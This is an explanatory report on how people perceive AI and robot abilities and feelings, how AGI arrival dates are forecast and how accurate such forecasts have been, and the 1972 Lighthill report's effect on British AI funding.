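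Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, quotes Weizenbaum's later account of how strong this tendency can be. His secretary had watched him work on his chatbot, ELIZA, for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

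One secretary's reaction is weak evidence for that conclusion, because people can respond to a machine as if it had a mind even when they don't believe it has one. She may have wanted privacy for what she was typing, as someone writing a diary would, without believing that the program understood her.

A more recent experiment measured the response and the belief separately. Caviola (2025) reviews the experiment, which he ran with Carter Allen, in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*. They instructed GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to behave as though it could suffer. In each of three rounds, participants could harm the AI and earn more money, or spare it and earn less. The AI described its pain at length and begged them to stop if they harmed it, and thanked them if they spared it.

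Participants rated the AI's capacity to suffer from 0 (none) to 100 (the same as a human's). The average was 9.5 before the game and 15.1 afterwards, so the pleading convinced very few people. But participants harmed the AI in an average of about 1.8 of the three rounds, so they turned down the extra money about 40 per cent of the time. Many said that harming it was "just wrong" or would reflect badly on their character. A version with a silent AI would help show how much the pleading mattered, since some people may dislike choosing to harm anything.

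Longer relationships may affect people more than a short game does. When the company behind Replika, an AI companion app, removed the app's erotic features, many users were distressed and compared the relationship to a human romance. Soldiers have held funerals for military robots. Caviola leaves open whether such people believe the machine has feelings or relate to it somewhat as they would to a character in a novel.

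### What humanoid robots do without help

Robot videos can mislead viewers in a different way. A robot that somersaults may only be copying a person, and it may not be able to make a bed. Viewers may assume it can, because a person who can land a somersault can almost certainly make a bed.

On 27 November 2026 the Chinese company Unitree released a video of humanoids that punched, ran and somersaulted. UA.News' *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* (2026) explains that the robots were copying operators who wore body sensors and special gloves, with a delay of about a tenth of a second. Unitree was open about this, and claimed that the movements matched by up to 99.8 per cent, but did not say how it measured the match.

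It is less clear how the robots were controlled in footage that Chinese state television broadcast six days later. A human-sized robot from the arms manufacturer Norinco crawled under obstacles, planted a dummy explosive and gestured to three four-legged robots. In another sequence, a humanoid copied the movements of a journalist wearing a motion-capture suit. Norinco says its robot can also patrol by itself, but nobody has independently verified this, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dévoile un robot soldat humanoïde qui dirige des chiens-robots* (2026).

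Some robots meant for the home are also remotely controlled. When 1X launched its Neo robot in October 2025, it advertised the humanoid as "consumer-ready", but a person standing off to the side was steering it. The Standard's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* (2026) quotes Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, as saying that most humanoids people see are either remotely operated or limited to very specific paths and chores. RealSense sells to robot makers, so Matthieu has no obvious reason to understate what their products can do.

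A remotely operated robot demonstrates that its motors, joints and balance are good enough for a movement, but not that any software could have decided to make it. In August 2026 a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing lay on the floor thrashing its arms and legs while staff struggled to shut it down. Many people online wrote that it had "gone wild", but Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributes the thrashing to a lost connection with the remote controller.

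Some humanoids now do useful but narrow jobs without an operator. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese factory where about a dozen Kuavo robots load and move parts for car wheels. In a year they handled more than 60,000 parts and succeeded over 98 per cent of the time. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps to reach that rate, because at first they could not hold the parts steadily. They are also slow, taking 35 to 40 seconds for a loading cycle that a skilled worker finishes in about 15 and a fixed robotic arm can finish in 10. The factory uses humanoids because they adapt more easily when production changes.

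The robots ran for about 1,000 hours. At 35 to 40 seconds a part, 60,000 parts would take roughly 600 hours, so the 1,000 hours is probably the total for all the robots. If so, each one worked less than 100 hours in the year, which a human employee would work in about three weeks. City News Service reports that such robots are at least eight years away from welding, painting and wiring.

Homes are harder for robots than factories because every home is different. The Californian company Figure tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes, on tasks that included tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. A trial counted as successful only if the robot finished the whole task. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports a success rate of 56 per cent, against 9 per cent for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. If the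 company's own results are right, that is a large improvement, but a household that bought the robot would still have to expect it to fail at nearly half its chores.

Announcements can also make robots seem more common than they are, because someone who reads only the headlines could easily mistake plans for robots already at work. Hyundai intends to put more than 25,000 of Boston Dynamics' Atlas robots into its own and Kia's factories by 2028. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a four-year target for warehouses that depends on successful trials. TimesLIVE's *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026) gives 2032 as the date for the German parts maker's full fleet, and the first robots will mostly move boxes.

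People may therefore overrate robot bodies, but none of the surveys covered so far measured this. A pollster would have to ask people what a particular robot can do unaided, then compare their answers with a test of that robot. The closest result suggests that people don't overrate them, since most Swedes in the 2024 survey said that machines will never do every type of job as well as people.

### What people believe about machine feelings

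The best evidence on beliefs about inner life comes from Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 American adults, chosen to represent the population, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. By subjective experience they meant a first-person point of view, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. These are the median probabilities that each group gave:

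| Statement | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system has subjective experience now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| One will by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| One will by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| None ever will | 10% | 25% |

The median American adult thought it very unlikely that a machine had feelings in 2024, and differed from the median AI researcher by only four percentage points. The averages were higher, at 16 per cent for the public and 12 per cent for researchers, because some people in each group gave much higher probabilities. The people who take the idea of a feeling machine seriously therefore include many AI researchers.

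The forecasts for 2100 depend on how the question is asked. The public's median estimate of the chance was 60 per cent when Dreksler and colleagues asked about 2100 directly. When they asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90 per cent, the median answer was 2075. The second question did not allow "never" as an answer, which probably made the dates too early.

Other studies also find that people attribute little feeling to present systems. In one that Caviola reviews, participants' median rating for the possibility that ChatGPT has conscious experience was 16 out of 100, though two-thirds gave a rating above zero. In a 2007 study, people thought that a social robot had about as much capacity for fear, pain and embarrassment as a dead person.

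Ali Ladak and Caviola tried to find out what would change people's minds. They asked participants to imagine the year 2200 and an hour-long video call with a warm, friendly new colleague called Emma, who looks and behaves exactly like a human. They then told participants that Emma is an AI and that experts unanimously agree she has real feelings. Even so, 70 per cent attributed more feeling to an ant than to Emma.

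The researchers then made Emma more humanlike. In one version the participant had known her for a year, and in another she was a digital copy of a human brain. They also gave her a lifelike robot body and, finally, a biological body with a chip for a brain. None of these changes raised her average rating much above the ant's.

Many participants explained that Emma wasn't biological. Others may simply have failed to imagine what meeting her would be like, and people are known to be bad at predicting their own emotional reactions. Expert opinion didn't help much either. In another comparison, telling people that experts considered an AI sentient moved the average rating by only about five points out of 100. (The review prints the two averages in an order that implies a fall, but describes a rise.)

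These answers are hard to reconcile with the forecasts in the table. The typical American adult thought it more likely than not that some AI will have subjective experience by 2100, but participants attributed little of it to Emma, a particular AI in 2200. Caviola lists this as an open question. One possible explanation is that people asked about "some AI system" can imagine whatever machine they would find convincing, while people asked about Emma have to judge one specific AI.

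So the claim that people overrate machine feelings describes the average person poorly. It may hold for some users of companion apps, and it fits how people behave towards machines better than what they say they believe. If anything, Emma suggests a risk that people will underrate machine feelings. Caviola warns that wrongly denying feelings to sentient AIs could cause suffering on an enormous scale, while wrongly attributing feelings to other AIs could lead a society to waste resources and resist sensible safety measures.

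Nobody can measure either error, because there is no accepted test for machine feelings. Caviola reports an expert consensus that current systems lack what sentience requires, but experts disagree about what consciousness is, and AI researchers are not necessarily experts on it. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, both groups gave a median chance of only 60 per cent that people would be able to tell if an AI had subjective experience.

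### Do people underrate intellectual work?

There is a better case that people underrate machines' intellectual abilities. In the forecasting panel used in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*, the public usually expected slower progress than experts did.

Beliefs about feelings may be part of the reason. In a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most members of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to match humans as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Among AI researchers, no majority thought so for any capability in the survey. Someone who thinks that a good judge must have feelings, and that machines have none, will conclude that no present machine could be a good judge, and may then ignore evidence about how well a machine decides cases.

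People probably also misjudge these machines because their abilities are uneven. GPT-5, for example, received full marks for mathematics and zero for forming new memories. Most people would not expect a colleague who forgot every conversation overnight to be good at mathematics, so a user who notices the forgetting may never try the machine on mathematics. A manager who reads about olympiad gold medals could just as easily make the opposite mistake and assume that the same system will learn the routines of an office.

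However, the evidence that people underrate machines' ability to do intellectual work comes from the Stanford chapter's comparison of public and expert forecasts, and the experts could be too optimistic.

It is no easier to judge whether people are right about present-day AI. In YouGov's 2026 poll, about three in ten Americans aged 45 and over said that AI was at least as good as humans at thinking and reasoning. Chen and colleagues would probably say that the other seven in ten underrate AI, while Gary Marcus, who is more sceptical, might well agree with that majority.

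A fairer test would use specific tasks. Researchers could show people a contract to check, a theorem to prove and a bed to make, ask whether a named system would finish each one unaided, and then have the system try. None of the surveys described here did this. Until somebody does, it is reasonable to infer from forecasts that the public underrates machines' ability to do intellectual work, but nobody can measure by how much.

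## Where do predicted arrival dates come from, and how accurate have they been?

Predicted arrival dates for humanlike machines come mostly from surveys of AI researchers, panels and websites that collect forecasts, extrapolations of a measured trend, and statements by the heads of AI companies. Market prices also imply forecasts, but indirectly. Nearly all of these dates are for machines that are humanlike in the work they can do.

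None of the four sources has a long record of accurate predictions. The most famous early prediction of a humanlike machine was decades too early, and several recent forecasts underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It asks some respondents for the year by which a machine will be feasible with a given probability, such as 50 per cent, and asks others for the probability that it will be feasible by a given year. The researchers then fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves, much as Zhang and Dafoe did with the American public's answers. The published median is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent.

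Forecasts can shift by ten to 15 years depending on whether the question asks for a year or a probability, according to Sarma and colleagues, even when the definition of the machine stays the same. Changing the definition shifts them far more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median was 2047. Others estimated when it would be possible, for any occupation, to build machines that do it better and more cheaply, and the median was 2116. These are the two dates that Fors Connolly and colleagues cited.

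These dates are very hard to reconcile. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. No individual respondent gave contradictory answers, because each answered only one of the questions. Sarma and colleagues write that the occupations question requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain some delay, but AI Impacts' definition requires only that such machines "could be built". A more likely explanation is that the surveyed researchers started looking for exceptions when asked about occupations, as the Swedes did when asked about all types of jobs.

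AI Impacts published its latest round in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median for tasks had come forward to 2042 and the median for occupations to 2098. The gap between the two questions has narrowed in each of the last two rounds:

| Survey taken in | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 | about 104 years |
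| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2042 figure comes from answers researchers gave in December 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the data were about 21 months old when published. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (10 per cent). It analysed 1,580 of these after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake.

The AI Impacts sample probably underrepresents staff at the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at the six venues it was drawn from. If those staff expect earlier dates than academics do, as their employers' public statements suggest, 2042 is too late as a summary of the whole field. Answers from the 90 per cent who did not respond could have moved the figure in either direction.

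Respondents are also experts in AI rather than in forecasting. A researcher who works on making image recognition slightly more efficient may never have thought hard about the 2040s. AI Impacts acknowledges that individual answers in the 2023 round differed widely, which a single median hides.

An easier definition gives much earlier dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. A further 19.4 per cent chose three to five years, which puts the median response in that range. The sample is too small to support exact percentages. Still, the easier definition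 and the two years of progress since AI Impacts' last round could plausibly account for most of the gap between these answers and 2042.

### Panels and forecasting platforms

In a panel, researchers question the same people repeatedly and usually ask more of them than in a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, launched one in June 2025. It includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who earned that label through unusual accuracy on geopolitical questions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The experts also had to explain their answers, and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in the first three rounds.

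In its round of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI, using a demanding definition. The system must be on sale and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

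Panellists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Then, assuming this would happen, they estimated the year. The median expert gave a probability of 80 per cent and a year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

Anyone who reports that "experts expect AGI by 2050" has dropped the assumption. The even odds by 2050 apply only if agreement comes before 2100, and experts gave that an 80 per cent chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The same multiplication works for the other dates that the institute published:

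| By | Chance if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent. If the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057, so quoting 2050 as the median date makes the experts sound about seven years more optimistic than they were. These calculations are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may have come from different people.

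The forecast is also about when panellists will agree that the machine exists, which could be well after it is built. Specialists already disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI. A detailed definition should limit such disputes, but somebody would still have to test a system in every non-physical occupation. According to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after critics showed that it had misdescribed a similar question, whose answer depended on the panel's own later opinion.

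Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus are open to anyone. Metaculus users enter a spread of probabilities, which they can revise at any time, and the site combines the entries and later scores them. Scoring encourages accuracy, but only weakly when a question may not be settled for a decade. Users can also see the crowd's current forecast, so their entries are not independent. Each forecast applies to the exact conditions written into the question. For Metaculus's "first general AI system", those conditions include a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. In a July 2026 list of the site's questions, the median forecast was October 2032 for that system and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one that needs no robotic skill.

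The crowd's median date for the first general system had moved two and a half years later since early 2025. When time passes without AGI, the median moves later even if forecasters don't change their views. Removing the months that had passed by July 2026 from the early-2025 forecast and rescaling the remaining probabilities gives a median of roughly 2033. The crowd's actual median was slightly earlier, so its members had, if anything, become a little more optimistic.

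### Extending a measured trend

Some forecasters try to rely less on opinion by measuring how fast AI is improving and extending the trend. The measure they use most comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

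A forecaster gets a date by assuming that the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed rate. If the horizon is now H₀ and doubles every d months, it will reach the target H in d × log₂(H/H₀) months.

Sarma and colleagues report a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or roughly 33 times as long, and reaching it takes about five doublings. The answer then depends on d. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024, against about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in May 2026, using a stricter version of the measure that requires 80 per cent success. Here is what each rate implies for month-long tasks:

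| Doubling time | Doublings needed | Month-long software tasks, half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 5 | autumn 2028 |
| 4.2 months | about 5 | late summer 2027 |
| 89 days | about 5 | early 2027 |

We can't tell from the data which rate will continue, or whether any of them will. The measured horizon also depends on the success rate chosen. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80 per cent horizon of only 3 hours and 6 minutes. An employer who wanted the model to work unsupervised would care more about the 80 per cent figure, and might want one for 99 per cent.

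METR could report a horizon only of "at least" 16 hours because its tasks had become too easy. It regards longer estimates from the current tasks as unreliable, since a model that completes nearly all of them gives little indication of where it would start to fail. The tasks are also self-contained software work, so a forecaster who uses this curve to predict a date for nurses or barristers is assuming that the trend holds for other kinds of work, which METR did not test.

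The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, uses these measurements in a fuller model. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the project uses METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) such a system needs. The model then predicts when a company will have that much, accounting for AI speeding up the research along the way.

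The predicted dates are sensitive to how much forecasters expect AI to speed up research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put the arrival of fully automated coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the forecasters had become less optimistic about the speed-up before coding is fully automated. Isshiki (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new central dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Isshiki, who edits a Japanese technology site, had thought the original scenario rather close to fortune-telling.

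Several newspapers made the revision look larger than it was by comparing the forecasters' old most likely years with their new medians. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* cites the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* among them. The project was partly responsible for the confusion, because the team kept 2027 in the title even though Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time *AI 2027* appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was still his most likely year, and that "it would be annoying to change".

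### Statements by company heads

The heads of AI companies give the dates that reach the most people, and governments, including the European Commission, use them too. These executives usually name one or two calendar years, give no probabilities, and only loosely define what they are predicting.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told an interviewer in December 2025 that AGI was "definitely not there now", according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). The following May, he told an audience at Google's developer conference that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity". In the interview that followed, in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible. He attributed the change to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path.

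Hassabis also said he had used "a little bit provocative" terms partly to make governments, economists and the public prepare more urgently. His admission was about his wording, and he called 2029 only a possibility, so it would be unfair to conclude that he chose the year for effect. But a listener who hears the phrase and the date together can't easily separate the warning from the estimate.

Company heads have other reasons to name an early date. They need investors to pay for data centres, and they want to hire people who would like to work on something historic. They also know things that outsiders don't. METR staff who worked inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 found that the company had trained several models in the previous six months without releasing them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the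 recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress is clear only when these models are included. Somebody looking only at public models could reasonably have thought the pace was unchanged.

The setting of a statement helps in judging it. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That is a target, and a company may set a target that it has much less than an even chance of meeting. Anthropic, on the other hand, wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports. A company can face lawsuits over a misleading prospectus, so its lawyers will have read that sentence much more carefully than anybody checks a conference speech.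 (They also have reason to list every conceivable risk, so the sentence is not proof that the threshold is near.)

### Predictions from 1965 to 2012

The most famous failed prediction came from Herbert Simon, an American economist who had helped write one of the first AI programs. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 no machine came close. Simon was among the best-informed people on the subject, so his mistake is a reason not to trust a date just because an expert gave it.

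Simon was not typical of his field, though. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists about when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Hardly any expected it within ten years, and the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. People who count language models as generally intelligent could call that a remarkably good guess, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while sceptics would say the date passed without AGI. Histories of AI tend to repeat Simon's prediction and skip Michie's poll, which makes early researchers as a group look more reckless than they were.

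In the best-known attempt to study such predictions systematically, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in 2012, all made since 1950. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whatever year it was made in. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and that both looked like the predictions that had already failed.

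Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When AI Impacts re-examined the data, it found that people working specifically towards AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. They may have known more, or optimists may have been more likely to choose to work on AGI.

The comparison with failed predictions has a separate weakness, which is that a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed. The failures were therefore bound to be mostly short-range forecasts. Michie's respondents, who answered 50 years, could not yet have been wrong. The collection also comes largely from people who chose to publish a date, and somebody who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to write an article about it. The study's remaining finding is that predictions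 cluster at around 20 years away, which is convenient because it is close enough to be interesting but far enough away that the predictor may never be held accountable.

It is too early to tell whether present-day methods are more accurate than earlier ones. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks forecasts whose outcomes are known. Researchers normally test forecasters by checking whether, for example, about 70 per cent of the events given a 70 per cent chance happened. AGI can arrive only once, so this test has to use forecasts on smaller questions.

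### Recent forecasts that were too slow

On some of those smaller questions, forecasters have recently underestimated progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80 per cent horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's forecast and close to the experts'.

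The panel's longer forecast also looks slow. The median expert expected an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Getting from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. If this horizon doubled only every seven months, the slowest of the rates above, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Experts who answered 2030 must either have expected progress to slow sharply or not have calculated how long the doublings would take.

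These misses don't show that the dates for AGI are too late. A forecast of AGI in 2050 can be proved too late only if AGI arrives sooner, and a longer time horizon on software tasks is only part of what AGI requires. Simon could have correctly predicted every program written in the following five years and still been wrong that machines could do any human work by 1985. However, repeated revisions in one direction are some evidence of bias. AI Impacts' median date for machines that can do every task moved earlier in every round, from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2042 in the 2024 round. If forecasters could have anticipated this pattern, they should have given earlier dates from the start.

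The largest recent surprise is how much AI is speeding up its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The paper argues that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. These are Anthropic's own figures, but outsiders have since looked at its work more closely.

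METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and analysing internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

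Few forecasters had expected this. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an acceleration at about 4 per cent, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The AI Futures Project had pushed back its predicted dates in December 2025 largely because it expected less help from AI at this stage, and the finding cast doubt on that assumption.

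The finding is uncertain, though. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. Including models from all developers gave a figure of 1.4. METR suggests that this gap may arise because the scores of Anthropic's older models are too low, or because Anthropic's models may be less finely tuned to tests than its rivals' are. Readers can't examine much of the evidence, because in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding information that could help other developers.

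Employees' own estimates were much higher. Those using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. If progress has only doubled, then either they overestimated their gains, or the work that AI speeds up isn't the main limit on progress, or both. The estimates came from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system, which are a poor way to measure something this important.

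Forecasters nevertheless brought their dates forward. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that can take over AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. His colleagues also now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding. She calls this a naive extrapolation.

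Mowshowitz thinks that the forecasters are right to shorten their timelines but that some are overreacting, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. His caution seems justified, because three years is a large change in a median to base mainly on one report about one company, and less than a year earlier the same project had moved its dates several years later. The new forecast can at least be tested soon, by checking at the end of 2027 whether Anthropic or a rival still needs people to do its research.

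## How did missed expectations change research funding in the twentieth century?

Funders of research into humanlike machines can judge its progress by comparing the results with what the researchers promised. In the best-known case, the British mathematician Sir James Lighthill reported in 1972 that attempts to build general-purpose robots had badly disappointed even the people working on them. Public funding for basic AI research in Britain soon ended. Lighthill usually gets the blame, although the funder had doubts before he started writing the report.

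### Why the funder wanted an outsider

The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, helped set up Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in the 1960s. By the time its director, Donald Michie, ran the 1972 poll on human-level machines, the department was in trouble, as Bushell (2025) explains in *Brain boxes*. The psychologist Richard Gregory, who had handled much of the routine administration, left in 1970. His colleagues quarrelled over who should take over this work and who could use the computers. The university considered giving one of them, the former chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a separate department for his group.

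The council was meanwhile worried that British AI was not delivering the promised results. It also faced a large bill because the two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted expensive American computers. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, turned to Lighthill, an eminent expert on fluids who held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge. Lighthill said he had no previous acquaintance with AI, and agreed to describe how the subject looked to a lay person after two months of reading and asking questions. According to archival papers cited in *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), he charged for 39 days at £12.60 a day, or £491.40 in all.

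The council said that it wanted an unbiased view, but Agar found that it had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems.

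### Three categories and the appeal of robots

Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it in early 1973 with four responses. The full text is in Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*. He divided AI into three categories:

| Category | Aim | Examples | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Replace people at specific tasks | Reading print, translation, working out chemical structures | Respectable progress, but less than researchers had hoped |
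| B: building robots | Imitate human abilities and link A to C | Stacking blocks, playing chess, conversing about a toy world | Even slower progress, and no good reasons for the work |
| C: computer-based study of the nervous system | Explain how brains and minds work | Models of vision, memory and language | Respectable progress, mostly of use to psychology |

Lighthill used "robot" for any device or program that imitates human abilities without trying to replace people at anything useful. A chess program was a robot, but a machine that packed parcels belonged in category A. Michie must have found the scheme familiar, because he had drawn the field as a dumbbell in an earlier report to the council, with automation at one end, study of the nervous system at the other and a question mark on the bar between them. Agar thinks Lighthill must have copied the drawing, directly or indirectly.

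Researchers defended category B by saying that it helped the other two. Lighthill took this argument seriously but suspected that robots had another attraction. They had long fascinated people, from medieval tales of the homunculus, an artificial little man, to *Frankenstein* and modern science fiction. He asked how far scientists should feel bound to "minister to the public's general penchant for robots" by building the best they could. He also repeated a theory that male scientists create things to make up for being unable to give birth, and noted that most robots operated in something like a child's world of games, puzzles and toy bricks.

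Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex who wrote the longest of the published replies, answered that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work. He was right, and the theory about childbirth is hard to take seriously. The question about the public is better, because a funder that shares the public's fascination with robots may well pay for an impressive demonstration without asking what anyone will learn from it.

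### Lighthill's case against general-purpose robots

His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that plans ahead has to consider sequences of actions, and n options at each of r steps produce nʳ sequences. With 30 options per step, there are 810,000 sequences for four steps and about 656 billion for eight, so a much faster computer can plan only slightly further ahead.

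Programs could avoid most of this searching if programmers gave them detailed human knowledge of the subject. DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, worked fairly well for this reason. But Lighthill saw the need for such knowledge as a serious setback for anyone who hoped to build a general intelligence. After about 25 years of work, the best chess programs played like experienced county club players in England. Lighthill thought even this modest success came mainly from the human skill built into their formulas for judging a position.

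The strongest counterexample was a program by Terry Winograd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that conversed in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired it and discussed it at length. But a large computer could barely manage a slow conversation about this very small world, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to make the method fail in a much larger one.

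He conceded that it might seem fairer to judge the field by its achievements than by its early hopes, but he thought the comparison with those hopes was justified because some people were still making "wild predictions". Respected scientists had written to tell him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with a human-scale store of knowledge, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000.

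These correspondents were unusually optimistic. Hardly anyone in Michie's poll that year expected human-level machines within ten years. Lighthill wrote that the published claims had gone further than most researchers expected, and that the failure of those claims had embarrassed them. So the field's most optimistic members helped set the standard by which he judged everyone in category B.

### What he forecast for the next 25 years

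Lighthill looked ahead to about 1997 and refused to base any research decision on speculation about the next century. He expected AI to split, with work on automation becoming more specialised and moving closer to engineering, as in a £40 million programme that Japan had just announced for factory assembly, and computer studies of the nervous system joining psychology and neurobiology. He expected research on general-purpose robots to keep falling short of its grander aims, lose prestige and then lose funding. He also reported that people who had studied the field generally believed no system built before 2000 would be able to learn effectively from a large and varied body of knowledge.

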